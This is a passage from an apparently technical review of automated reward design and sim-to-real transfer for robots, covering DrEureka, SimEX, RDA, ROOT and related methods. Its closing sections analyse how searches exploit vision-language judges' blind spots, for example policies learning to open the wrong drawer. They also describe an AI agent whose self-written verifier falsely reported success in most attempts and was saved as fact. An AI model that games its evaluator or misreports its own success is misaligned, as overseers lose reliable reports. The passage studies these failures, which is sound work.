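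Two of the comparison methods did test policies on the real robot during the search. The cross-entropy method samples several randomization settings, trains and tests a policy for each, and then samples again near the best ones. It ran four rounds of four policies. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model that predicts real performance from the settings and uses it to choose which settings to try next. It started with eight policies and then added eight more, one at a time, so each method used 16 real evaluations. Starting from the physics prior's ranges, the cross-entropy method reached 1.46 m/s and Bayesian optimization reached 1.28 m/s. When the cross-entropy method started from the simulator's default values instead, its final policies did not walk at all.

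DrEureka beat both the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimization. It took 3 hours, compared with 10 and 20 respectively, because it can train all its policies in parallel. This is good evidence for the language model's estimates about physics, but weaker evidence against using real feedback, because 16 noisy scores are very little for a numerical method to set ranges for 13 parameters with no information about what they mean.

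### A cube and a yoga ball

In the second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. The policy received the hand's joint angles but no information about the cube. With the human-designed setup, the cube turned 3.24 radians, about half a turn, and stayed in the hand for the full 20 seconds. DrEureka's best policy turned it 9.39 radians without dropping it. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube only 4.67 radians and held it for 16.3 seconds. Most of the advantage over the human design therefore depended on finding the best policy, which required tests on the real hand.

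For the third task, the Go1 had to balance on a yoga ball. Nobody had published a simulation setup for this, and the simulator could represent the ball only as a rigid sphere. The real ball was hollow and bouncy, and it gave way under the robot's feet. The prompt for the randomization step included this information, and GPT-4 responded with wide ranges for the ball's friction and bounciness. These ranges make the rigid ball less predictable, but they cannot make it behave like a soft one.

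The robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory and 10.7 seconds in simulation. The simulated trials included random pushes and difficult physical conditions, so they were probably harder. In the laboratory, a person also held the robot on a horizontal leash to keep it within a safe radius. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot walked on the ball for more than four minutes, over grass and wooden bridges.

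This is DrEureka's most impressive demonstration, and it shows that a simulator can be wrong about something central to a task and still be good enough to train in. But Ma and colleagues tested no alternative on the ball, so it is unclear how much the randomization contributed. It would also be risky to expect the same on other tasks, because a balancing robot can keep correcting itself, while a policy that has to insert a peg or hold a patient's arm may be unable to recover after misjudging the contact.

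### Choosing among the 16 policies

DrEureka has no way to select its best policy in simulation, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation. Each policy trains under its own range of conditions, so the training scores are not comparable. A designer could test all 16 policies under the same simulated conditions, but would have to guess which conditions resemble the real floor or the real cube, and a wrong guess would make the ranking unreliable.

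The method reduces the number of real fitness queries but still needs some. The reward search runs in the simulator, and then someone has to run the 16 final policies on the real robot, returning it to the start and measuring the result each time. This takes an afternoon for a small walking robot, but a hospital could not try 16 policies on patients to find the gentlest.

The last selection matters more on the cube task than on the quadruped task. Deploying one of the 16 quadruped policies at random would lose about a tenth of the best policy's speed on average, but on the cube task it would lose half of the rotation. Some of the best policy's lead is probably luck, because picking the highest of 16 noisy real scores favors overestimates, just as picking the highest simulated score does.

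### One task in four simulators

In *HARBOR*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) automate more of the work around the search, using language-model agents to build the simulated task, write the reward, choose the randomization and tune the learning algorithm, with automatic checks between stages. They applied the system to four manipulation tasks in four different simulators, then ran each resulting policy ten times on real robots. The table gives simulated success followed by real success.

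| Task | IsaacLab | ManiSkill | Genesis | MJLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | 89% / 50% | 94% / 60% | 94% / 60% | 22% / 10% |
| Put a cube in a drawer | 94% / 60% | 65% / 40% | 78% / 40% | 12% / 0% |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100% / 80% | 100% / 80% | 94% / 80% | 100% / 20% |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 97% / 90% | 93% / 70% | 97% / 70% | 0% / 0% |

Real success was lower in 15 of the 16 cases, and both rates were zero in the other. Large differences in simulation mostly persisted on the real robot. The exception was the box task, where policies from IsaacLab and MJLab both had perfect simulated scores, but the IsaacLab policy lifted the real box in eight of ten trials and the MJLab policy in only two. Even with ten trials each, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. A reward search run in MJLab would not have detected this problem, and it could not use simulated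 success to rank candidates once several had reached 100%.

HARBOR's transfer also relied on recordings of real robot movements, which users supplied so the system could fit the simulator's physical parameters, and on human feedback about the randomization ranges. DrEureka used neither. Li and colleagues acknowledge that getting a policy onto a physical robot still took manual engineering.

*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li and colleagues, found few studies that measure whether an individual program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. In one, 8 of 10 tasks solved in reconstructed scenes transferred to the robot. In another, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Those programs ran in simulations built to match one particular scene, which probably helped them transfer.

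### Correcting the simulator from real trials

If some real trials are unavoidable, they can guide the search as well as select the final controller. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes an early method that tests a few controllers on the robot, learns from the results where the simulator is reliable, and searches for controllers that score well and are also likely to transfer. The method does not change the simulator.

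Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*, change the simulator. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs, builds a rough simulation from a photograph of the workspace. It then practices there on tasks it invents, improving a toolbox of functions for seeing and moving objects. After that it gets five trials on the real robot. Each one starts the same cycle:

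1. The robot runs a program written with the current toolbox, and the system records what happens.
2. The same program runs in the simulator. If the outcome differs in a way that matters, the agent edits the simulator until it reproduces the real behavior.
3. The agent proposes explanations for what went wrong and writes four different repairs.
4. All four repairs run in the corrected simulator, on the failed trial and on five new scenes. The agent looks at the results, decides how far to trust them, and chooses what to try on the robot next.

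The five trials took about 10 minutes per task. The finished toolboxes succeeded in 10 of 10 real trials at moving plates into a container, 8 of 10 at folding a towel, and 8 of 10 at scanning barcodes. A version modeled on DrEureka's principle, with practice in simulation and no real trials before deployment, succeeded in 2 of 30 trials across the same tasks. This version also wrote code instead of training policies on a reward, so the result is not a test of DrEureka itself.

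Hu and colleagues ran a larger comparison to separate the value of the real trials from that of the corrected simulator, with a second simulator standing in for the real robot. All three versions below practiced in the first simulator in the same way. The figures are averages over seven tasks of each type.

| Tasks | No trials in the target | Five trials, direct repair | Five trials, corrected simulator |
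|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | 27% | 79% | 94% |
| Towels | 36% | 39% | 67% |
| Barcodes | 1% | 58% | 85% |

For plates and barcodes, most of the improvement came from seeing a few real failures, and the corrected simulator added 15 points for plates and 27 for barcodes. For towels, the real trials alone barely helped, perhaps because a badly folded towel doesn't show which movement was wrong. Overall, five trials helped the agent far more than 16 helped the numerical methods on the quadruped. The agent learned from a full recording of each failure, whereas those methods received only a score.

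SimEX improves code rather than a reward function, and it can test a repair without training anything. A reward search could likewise correct its simulator after each real trial and then retrain its best candidates there, though this would take more computing time. Each real trial would still need a reset and a score. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a person reset the scene every time.

Making a simulator match recorded trials does not guarantee better policies. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) notes that when a system involves chance, a model's predictive accuracy may not correspond to how well the policies trained in it perform in reality. It proposes adjusting the simulator's parameters to maximize real performance directly, which requires further real evaluations. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts SimEX with F4R, a method that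 rebuilds each real failure as a simulated scene and keeps the scene only if the current policy fails there too. This checks whether the simulator reproduces the failures that matter for training, without requiring it to be accurate everywhere.

### When there is no usable simulator

Some tasks, such as moving a patient in a sickroom, have no simulator worth searching in, because nobody can write down the physics of the room or how the patient feels about being moved. One substitute is a learned simulator, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens after each action. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong positive correlations on four manipulation tasks between policies' scores in such a network and their scores on the real robot. Those policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, so they probably stayed close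 to the kind of behavior in the recordings.

A reward search trains policies by reinforcement learning, which pushes them toward behavior unlike the recordings a learned simulator was trained on. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a network that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Further training on recorded data made every copy of the network better at predicting the robot's movements, but most copies then produced worse walking policies. The failed policies were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original developers' policy, where accuracy on the recordings is no evidence that the simulator is accurate. One recording contained no falls, and simulators trained on it almost never predicted one, so training in them does not teach a policy to avoid falling. The paper does not establish why the better predictors gave worse policies, but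 its results are a reason not to judge a learned simulator by prediction error alone.

Without a simulator, a designer can still score candidate rewards on recorded successes and failures, as Yang and colleagues did, or let the robot learn directly on hardware. Recordings can filter out bad rewards, but they are poor evidence that a new controller will work. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a robotic endoscopy system whose controller looked sound when replayed against recorded data. On the physical system, all 16 insertion attempts failed and ended in emergency stops. A coding agent then revised the controller using physical attempts that people had labeled as successes or failures. Over four versions, the number of successful insertions rose from 2 to 17 out of 21.

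## Replacing the fitness function with human or model judgments

For tasks like the simulated backflip, the simulator provides resets but no fitness function. The designer can write one or have a person or a model judge the results.

### Why a fitness function is hard to write

A fitness function only has to score finished behavior, but it still has to define good behavior in terms of quantities a computer can measure. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) tests whether a simulated four-legged robot is crawling sideways like a crab by checking which feet touch the ground together. A foot counts as touching when it is less than 5 centimeters up or, if that rule finds too few contacts, when it is in the lowest 30% of its own height range. The test also smooths the signal, sets a minimum sideways speed, and checks vertical motion and rotation. The resulting score measures how the legs coordinate,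 but not whether the robot keeps its body low, which the instruction also asked for.

Designing a fitness function takes trial and error, just as designing a reward does. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* considered scoring sportsmanship in a racing game by the time a car spends touching other cars. But some of its policies gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, so the score also had to include time spent off the track.

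Both teams wrote these scores to evaluate finished policies and used judges during the search. The table compares five methods of this kind. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes LEARN-Opt, and *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduced RDA.

| Method | What the judge receives | What it returns | What scored the final policies |
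|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka with human feedback | A person watches the policy | Written comments | 20 people |
| Gran Turismo system | A model gets video and race data for two policies | A preference | Race statistics |
| LEARN-Opt | Model-written code gets a table of states and actions | A vote for one candidate | Hand-written metrics |
| RDA | A model gets video frames and reward values | A score and a reason for each stage of the task | Another model and the benchmark's success tests |
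| ROOT | A model gets videos from several angles | A written critique | Three other models, simulator measurements and people |

### Written comments from a person

Ma and colleagues tried human feedback on a simulated humanoid learning to run. A person watched each policy and wrote a comment, which replaced Eureka's automatic report. The published exchange shows one reward function per round, so the person didn't have to rank a batch.

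In one comment, the person said that the robot's legs alternated but its torso was very low, like a duck walk. GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso, added a reward for height and penalized a low torso. With the next policy, the robot hopped forward on one foot. GPT-4 added penalties for unequal use of the legs and for fast rotation, but it also dropped the penalty for a low torso. The person had to read the code to notice this, and then asked GPT-4 to restore the penalty.

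The reward code has a problem that the people commenting on the gait never mention. Its term for alternating legs rewards the difference between two joint readings at a single instant, so a robot can earn that reward by holding one pose. A person who comments on the gait can catch such a mistake only if it makes the gait look wrong.

Ma and colleagues showed 20 people two videos in random order, one of the policy trained with human comments and one of the policy from Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, although it ran a little slower. The raters were unfamiliar with the work, so the check was independent, but it covered only two policies on one task. The losing policy also came from a search that ranked candidates by forward progress alone. A harder test would have used a reward that GPT-4 wrote after being told at the start to produce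 a stable, upright gait, as in DrEureka's safety instruction. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement required watching the robot.

At 30 seconds per policy, a person could watch all 80 candidates from one Eureka search in 40 minutes. But the person has to be available after every round and apply the same standard each time. Ma and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could write the comments from video instead.

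### Pairwise preferences in a racing game

The Gran Turismo system combines a model's preferences with a person's comments. Its main point of comparison is GT Sophy, an agent that outraced top human players. Experts refined GT Sophy's eight-component reward function over a long period. The new system received only a one-line task: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship."

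A search has four rounds, each with the same steps:

1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the preferences from earlier rounds.
3. The system trains a policy on each of the five, for a fifth of the normal training time.
4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of policies, and the system ranks them by the results.
5. One of the researchers comments on the winning policy, and the comment goes into the next prompt with the winning reward function and its training statistics.

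For each comparison, GPT-4.1 receives the first lap or first three minutes of each policy's driving, whichever is shorter, as 15-second clips with numerical data from the game. It describes the two policies' clips side by side. A language model then reads all the descriptions and must pick the better policy, with no ties allowed. The researchers found it important to show both clips together, since a slightly inaccurate description does little harm if it still identifies the better driver.

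The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy $i$ a strength $b_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i}+e^{b_j}},$$

and fits the strengths to the recorded preferences. With five policies and one comparison for each of the ten pairs, this gives the same order as counting wins. The model becomes more useful when a judge can't compare every pair. A batch of 16, for example, has 120 pairs.

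The filter uses a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. Let $D$ be the set of recorded preferences between pairs of driving recordings. A reward function $R$ agrees with a preference if it gives the preferred recording a higher average reward per step. If $R$ agrees with $P$ of the preferences, then

$$\sigma(R, D) = \frac{2P - |D|}{|D|}.$$

The coefficient is 1 if $R$ agrees with every preference and −1 if it agrees with none. Random guessing would average 0, and agreement with 21 of 30 preferences would give 0.4.

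Like CARD's check, the filter needs no training, but it has no data in the first round and only 30 recorded preferences by the last. The researchers later found that the coefficient predicted the judge's subsequent preferences clearly better than chance only with about 100 recorded preferences. They concluded that the filter probably did little for their results, so the system may have been discarding half of its candidates more or less arbitrarily.

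To evaluate the method, the researchers ran ten searches and trained policies on each final reward function for the full training time. Each policy drove 100 four-lap races against 19 game-controlled cars, starting from last place. A policy was counted as finishing last if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. One comparison method, Text2Reward, writes a single reward function per round and has a person comment on it. Another version of the system used comments from a language model instead of a person.

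| | Full system | Text2Reward | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the driving limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Searches that beat GT Sophy's average place | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best policy's distance from the leader (m) | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

The human expert regularly ranks in the top 5% of players, so even the system without human comments produced one very fast driver. Human comments most clearly improved rule-following, with 10 valid searches compared with 3 without them. The evidence for ranking several candidates is weaker, because the difference between beating GT Sophy in three searches and in one could easily be luck. The 243-meter result also comes from the best of ten searches, and someone had to select that policy using the race statistics, which the search was supposed to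 do without.

These statistics come from the game rather than from GPT-4.1, so they are a good independent check on speed and contact. They measure sportsmanship only roughly, and developers normally leave that to human judges. Ten people familiar with the game also compared pairs of policies, and GPT-4.1's judgments matched theirs nearly as often as the people agreed with one another.

The five reward functions the judge chose from may have been less varied than their number suggests. When the researchers retuned the weights of the components, the generated functions became almost perfectly correlated with the best one, so they had differed mainly in how they weighted similar components.

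Two further experiments are more like the backflip. The goal in one was a car that races in reverse, and in the other a car that drifts as much as possible. Human viewers judged that a single search was enough for each, but the researchers had no measure of how well the cars performed.

### Metrics that a model writes

LEARN-Opt has language models write the missing fitness function. It gives them a written description of the system and the goal, but not the simulator's source code. After training the first batch of policies, it builds three analyzers. For each analyzer, a model reasons about what good performance would look like, proposes a metric, and writes two programs, one to compute the metric from recorded states and actions and another to rank the candidate reward functions by it. The analyzers vote, and the winning reward function goes back to the model with its metric values. LEARN-Opt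 reuses the same analyzers in every later round.

LEARN-Opt and Eureka each ran ten searches on each of five simulated tasks. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, wrote the reward functions. The researchers scored the results with their own simple metrics, such as average forward speed, which Eureka had access to during its searches but LEARN-Opt did not. The table shows the best and average results of the ten searches, using policies trained on the final reward functions with new random seeds.

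| Task | Default reward | Eureka: best / average | LEARN-Opt: best / average | LEARN-Opt with given metrics: best / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 | 3.38 / 6.88 |
| Quadcopter (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Ant (speed) | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 | 7.49 / 7.01 |
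| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 | 5.14 / 4.53 |
| Cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.16 |

The best LEARN-Opt search beat the best Eureka search on three of the five tasks, but on average both methods did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five. The researchers conclude that users need several searches to find a good reward. This need for several searches weakens the claim that LEARN-Opt needs no metric, because someone who runs ten searches has to choose among ten reward functions, and the "best" results in the table were chosen using the hand-written metrics. The analyzers could make that choice instead, but these figures don't show how well they would choose.

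The last column gives the results for the same method with the hand-written metrics instead of the analyzers. On the ant, the average score rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The quadcopter's score also improved, while the humanoid's and the cabinet's hardly changed and the pole's got worse. A reliable fitness function can therefore make a search much more consistent, even when it barely improves the best result.

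In a separate test, the researchers compared the analyzers' choices with those of the hand-written metrics on 150 sets of candidates. Adding analyzers improved the choices up to about three analyzers, but adding metrics per analyzer made them worse. The researchers used this test to choose three analyzers with one metric each, so hand-written metrics influenced the method's design as well as its evaluation.

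All five tasks have a goal that a person can score in a line or two of code. The results show that a model can often write a usable metric for such a goal. They offer little evidence that it could do so for a backflip, where somebody would first have to decide which columns in a table of joint angles show good style.

### Scores for each stage of a task

RDA judges behavior from video. It first divides an instruction into about five to ten stages. After training, GPT-5 receives the reward code, the values of the reward components and 20 images from a trial. It gives each stage a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reason. RDA averages the scores over three trials per policy, keeps the policy with the highest average, and uses the reasons to revise both the stages and the reward.

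In one example, a simulated humanoid had to walk behind a box and push it to a target, but it moved the box by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 scored the hand-placement stage at 0.5 and changed the stage's description to require both palms on the box throughout the push. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of two hand-contact scores, one for each hand, so pushing with the torso alone would earn little. These scores only approximate contact, because they measure how close each hand is to the middle of the box's rear face.

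Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own rewards on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. Both search methods used GPT-5 and the same training budget. "Alignment" is GPT-4.1's rating of how well the videos match the instruction, and the benchmarks' tests measure "success."

| Method | Tabletop: alignment / success | Humanoid: alignment / success |
|---|---|---|
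| Human-written dense reward | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.47 / slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA's advantage is entirely in alignment. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over GPT-5 as the judge to reduce bias, but the same company makes both models, and the two may share blind spots. On the box task, success reached 100% within two rounds, but the alignment score, which started at 0.30, didn't reach 0.68 until later rounds. The success test can't confirm that later improvement, and no human raters checked it. The scale is also unclear, because Lee and colleagues say they divide a rating from 1 to 5 by five, which can't give less than 0.2, but they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on this task.

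There is better evidence that the video analysis helps the search. On two of the tasks, Lee and colleagues added it to a version of Eureka that also reused trained policies between rounds. Alignment rose from 0.35 to 0.82, and success, which doesn't depend on a model's judgment, rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

RDA doesn't rank candidates by the benchmark's success test, but it still uses the test when writing the reward. The prompt includes the success condition and an instruction to add a large bonus when the policy meets it. In the initial reward for the box task, this bonus is 8, while all the other components add up to at most 1.1 per step. A designer who wants a backflip would have no such condition to put in the reward.

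### Critiques from video and a record of past attempts

ROOT takes a written critique from its judge instead of a score. After each training run, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives videos of the policy from several angles and describes how the behavior differs from the request. ROOT stores this description in a tree with the reward code, the policy and its statistics, and each revision becomes a branch of the reward it started from. A language model chooses the next experiment in three separate roles, which propose a change, criticize the proposal, and make the decision. They can return to an old reward if later versions made the behavior worse. At the end, ROOT compares the written descriptions and returns the policy that seems to match the request best.

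ROOT also uses measurements in its search, instructing the model to trust the simulator when a video description conflicts with the robot's measured survival or motion. For trotting and pacing, its instructions also require a reward component for the timing of foot contacts, so a person supplied part of the solution.

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven simulated movement tasks against five other methods. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write rewards. Three models that had no part in the search rated the final policies from 1 to 5 for posture and coordination, with access to simulator facts about falls. One of the three, Gemma 4, was developed by Google, as was the judge used in the search. ROOT averaged 4.14, compared with 3.56 for the best of the other methods. Its results on the simulator measurements were more mixed. The table compares each ROOT result with that of the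 method that scored highest on these measurements among the other five.

| Task | ROOT: simulator score / models' rating | Best other method: simulator score / models' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trot on four legs | 86.8% / 4.67 | Eureka, 79.6% / 4.67 |
| Canter on four legs | 70.5% / 3.61 | LAPP, 70.8% / 3.22 |
| Crawl like a crab | 47.7% / 4.44 | Text2Reward, 65.2% / 2.72 |
| Creep like a spider | 35.5% / 3.89 | LAPP, 54.4% / 3.89 |

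LAPP trains policies on a language model's preferences. Its trotting policy scored 0.0% in the simulator, but the three models still rated it 3.94. Sadikoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' ratings alone can't establish correct coordination. But the models may not have been entirely wrong. The simulator score for trotting multiplies survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, so a recognizable trot at the wrong speed could also score near zero.

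People could have settled such disagreements. In blind comparisons on the other three tasks in the table, raters chose ROOT's video over another method's in 51–63% of cases, excluding ties. Sadikoglu and colleagues see this as evidence that the contact score misses part of what people look for on the crab and spider tasks. But the percentages combine all the other methods, including some that almost completely failed, such as Eureka and CARD, which scored 1.8% and 1.4% on the crab task. ROOT could win many comparisons against those methods and still lose to the policy with the best simulator score. It would also take nearly 10,000 judgments to distinguish 51% from an even split.

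ROOT's average simulator score over three tasks fell from 51.2% to 10.7% without the record of past attempts, and to 1.9% without both the record and the videos. Sadikoglu and colleagues didn't test removing only the videos. Their error bars come from repeated tests of one selected policy, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the whole search were run again.

The trotting policy also ran on a real Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. Over seven or eight trials per controller, the robot's diagonal legs kept a more consistent rhythm with this policy than with the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward. The manufacturer's controller came closer to moving the legs of each diagonal pair at the same time. These measurements came from force sensors in the feet, so they don't depend on any model's judgment.

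### Training runs and resets

A judge can compare policies only after they have been trained, and training still takes the most time and compute. The Gran Turismo search trains 20 policies, each for a fifth of the length of a full run. A full run takes about ten days on one data-center GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the search takes about 40 days on one such setup, and training the final policy takes another ten. RDA uses 240 to 360 GPU-hours for each humanoid task.

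All five methods also depend on a simulator that can be reset. Every Gran Turismo policy starts its races from last place on the same track, so it is reasonable to compare their driving. For the robot that tidies a home, a model's preference between two videos would be no fairer than a count of toys, because both could depend on how the previous policy left the room.

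## How a search exploits the errors of its judge

When a vision-language model replaces the fitness function, as in RDA and ROOT, its mistakes affect which policies the search keeps. An occasional wrong answer is tolerable when the model judges a single trial, but a search uses hundreds of its judgments and keeps the policies rated highest, so it tends to keep the ones that the model has overrated.

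### What an accuracy of 77% means

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robots. The recordings came from 14 public sources, 12 of them using real robots, and each source supplied its own success labels. Each model received the instruction and images for an attempt and classified the attempt as a success or a failure. The benchmark reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5.

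The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved. No model exceeded 0.60 on contact-intensive assembly, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated. None of the five models trained specifically to detect robot failures beat the general-purpose model it was built on.

Now suppose that a search has trained 1,000 policies, that 5% of them can do the task, and that the judge is right 77% of the time about good and bad policies alike. It accepts about 39 of the 50 good policies, but also about 219 of the 950 bad ones. The share of accepted policies that are good is

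$$\frac{0.05\times0.77}{0.05\times0.77+0.95\times0.23}\approx 0.15 .$$

If half the policies were good, 77% of the accepted ones would be real successes. FailBench's mix is close to that, with 54% failures, so a benchmark score is a poor guide to the first rounds of a hard search, when nearly every policy fails. The problem eases as the search produces more good policies. When 20% are good, 46% of the accepted ones are real successes.

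### Random errors and blind spots

A search can give each policy several trials and average the verdicts. If the judge's errors are random, a policy with a true success rate of $f$ receives an average score of

$$0.77f+0.23(1-f)=0.23+0.54f .$$

Better policies still score higher, so with enough trials the ranking comes out right. The errors only increase the number of trials needed. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 350 trials of each with a perfect judge and about 1,300 with this one.

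A blind spot is a kind of failure that the judge reliably accepts. A policy that always fails in this way scores 100%, while a perfect policy scores 77% because the judge rejects some of its successes. Running more trials makes the search more likely to select the failing policy.

Such policies can win even if they are rare, because a large search is as likely to find a rare exploit as an equally rare success. If one candidate reward in 100 produces such a policy, a full Eureka experiment will almost certainly include at least one.

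Asking the same judge again about the same trials removes only the random part of its error. In the 5% example, suppose the judge misses good policies at random but always accepts the same 219 bad ones. Unlimited repetition would recover all 50 good policies, but the share of real successes among accepted policies would rise only from 15% to 19%.

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of their three strongest models. The vote reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone and about 0.82 expected if the models' errors were independent. On contact-intensive assembly, the vote's balanced accuracy was 0.55. Of the attempts that at least one of the two best models misjudged, both misjudged 27%. The figure would be 14% for two independent judges that each misjudge a quarter of attempts.

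The models may also share a tendency to count a robot's attempt as a success when the evidence is unclear. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of one model, Gemma 4, and found that it often identified the uncertain detail correctly and then answered "success" anyway. Its wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones. They inspected only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, so this tendency is a plausible explanation for the errors but not a measured one.

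In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern of a judge's errors matters. A simulated robot arm had to stack one cube on another or place it in a tray. In each round, a scripted controller made 100 attempts with varied settings, a vision-language model judged each one a success or a failure, and a program refitted the settings to the accepted attempts. As a control, they shuffled the model's verdicts among the true successes, and separately among the true failures. This kept the number of errors in each round the same, but the errors no longer depended on how the robot had succeeded or failed.

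The largest effect came from a judge that tended to accept cubes lying on the table behind the tray. After six rounds, the controller succeeded in 75.8% of attempts with the real verdicts and 92.8% with the shuffled ones. It left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts with the real verdicts and 1.2% with the shuffled ones. The real verdicts clearly led to more of the expected failures in four of the eight combinations of judge, task and camera, and the difference was uncertain in the other four.

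A judge that makes fewer errors overall can still make most of them on one kind of failure. Guan and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B accepted about 10% of failures in their test scenes, compared with 21% for the smaller and older Qwen3-VL-8B. But on a separate set of attempts, one kind of failure, a cube still in the gripper and seen from an oblique camera, made up 62% of the newer model's false acceptances and 28% of the older model's.

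### Training a policy on a judge's score

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when reinforcement learning uses a visual judge's score as its reward. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The judge was Robometer, a model trained to score robot videos against an instruction. Luo and colleagues trained five copies of a policy on Robometer's score and five on the simulator's exact measure of completion.

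| Change after training (percentage points) | Robometer's score | Simulator's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | +10.2 | +13.9 |
| Failed, and opened the upper drawer instead | +10.9 | +1.6 |

A developer could easily miss this, because task success went up. Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognize. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to chance.

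Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training rewards a high score $r$ but penalizes departures from the original policy $\pi_0$, the best new policy produces each behavior $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi(\tau)\propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. Under weak training, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for everything the policy does. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the overall average was 0.32, so both increased. The judge did not have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. It only had to prefer the wrong drawer to doing nothing useful.

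The formula also correctly predicted in advance that, in a task of stacking a red cube next to a decoy, training on Robometer would increase decoy stacking in one of three arrangements. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The drawer result also held on a physical arm, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure.

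### Failures that move out of view

A judge's error rate can rise even when nothing is exploiting it. In their main experiment, Guan and colleagues refitted the tray controller using only successes that the simulator had confirmed. The vision-language model watched from a low camera in front of the tray but did not influence training.

The important failure here is a "hover," in which the arm keeps holding the cube above the tray floor. The camera shows the gap beneath the cube when the cube is above the rim, but the tray wall hides the gap when the cube is lower. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it.

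| | Untrained controller | Refitted controller |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 52.6% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The refitted controller is better in every practical sense and produces far fewer undetected failures. But the judge missed half of the remaining hovers, whereas anyone who had measured it on the untrained controller would have expected it to miss a third.

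Part of the shift is specific to this controller. It uses the same height settings for releasing the cube and for holding it, so learning to release lower also produces lower hovers. Refitting to every attempt, successful or not, was enough to raise the share of hovers the judge accepted to 41.4%. The refitted controllers produced only 175 hovers across 20 runs. A neural network policy might not shift in the same way, though any policy that eliminates its obvious failures first would tend to be left with the subtle ones.

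### A check that an agent wrote for itself

In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that write and improve control programs for robots. In one setting, the agents practiced in simulation with no outside judge and had to write their own tests of success.

One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, built a program to verify that an object was in place. It calibrated this verifier on 16 attempts, but nothing had moved in the three that failed, so the calibration included no failures in which something moved. The verifier then reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent also used the verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping. It then saved the verdict as a fact in its notes, which carried over to every later session.

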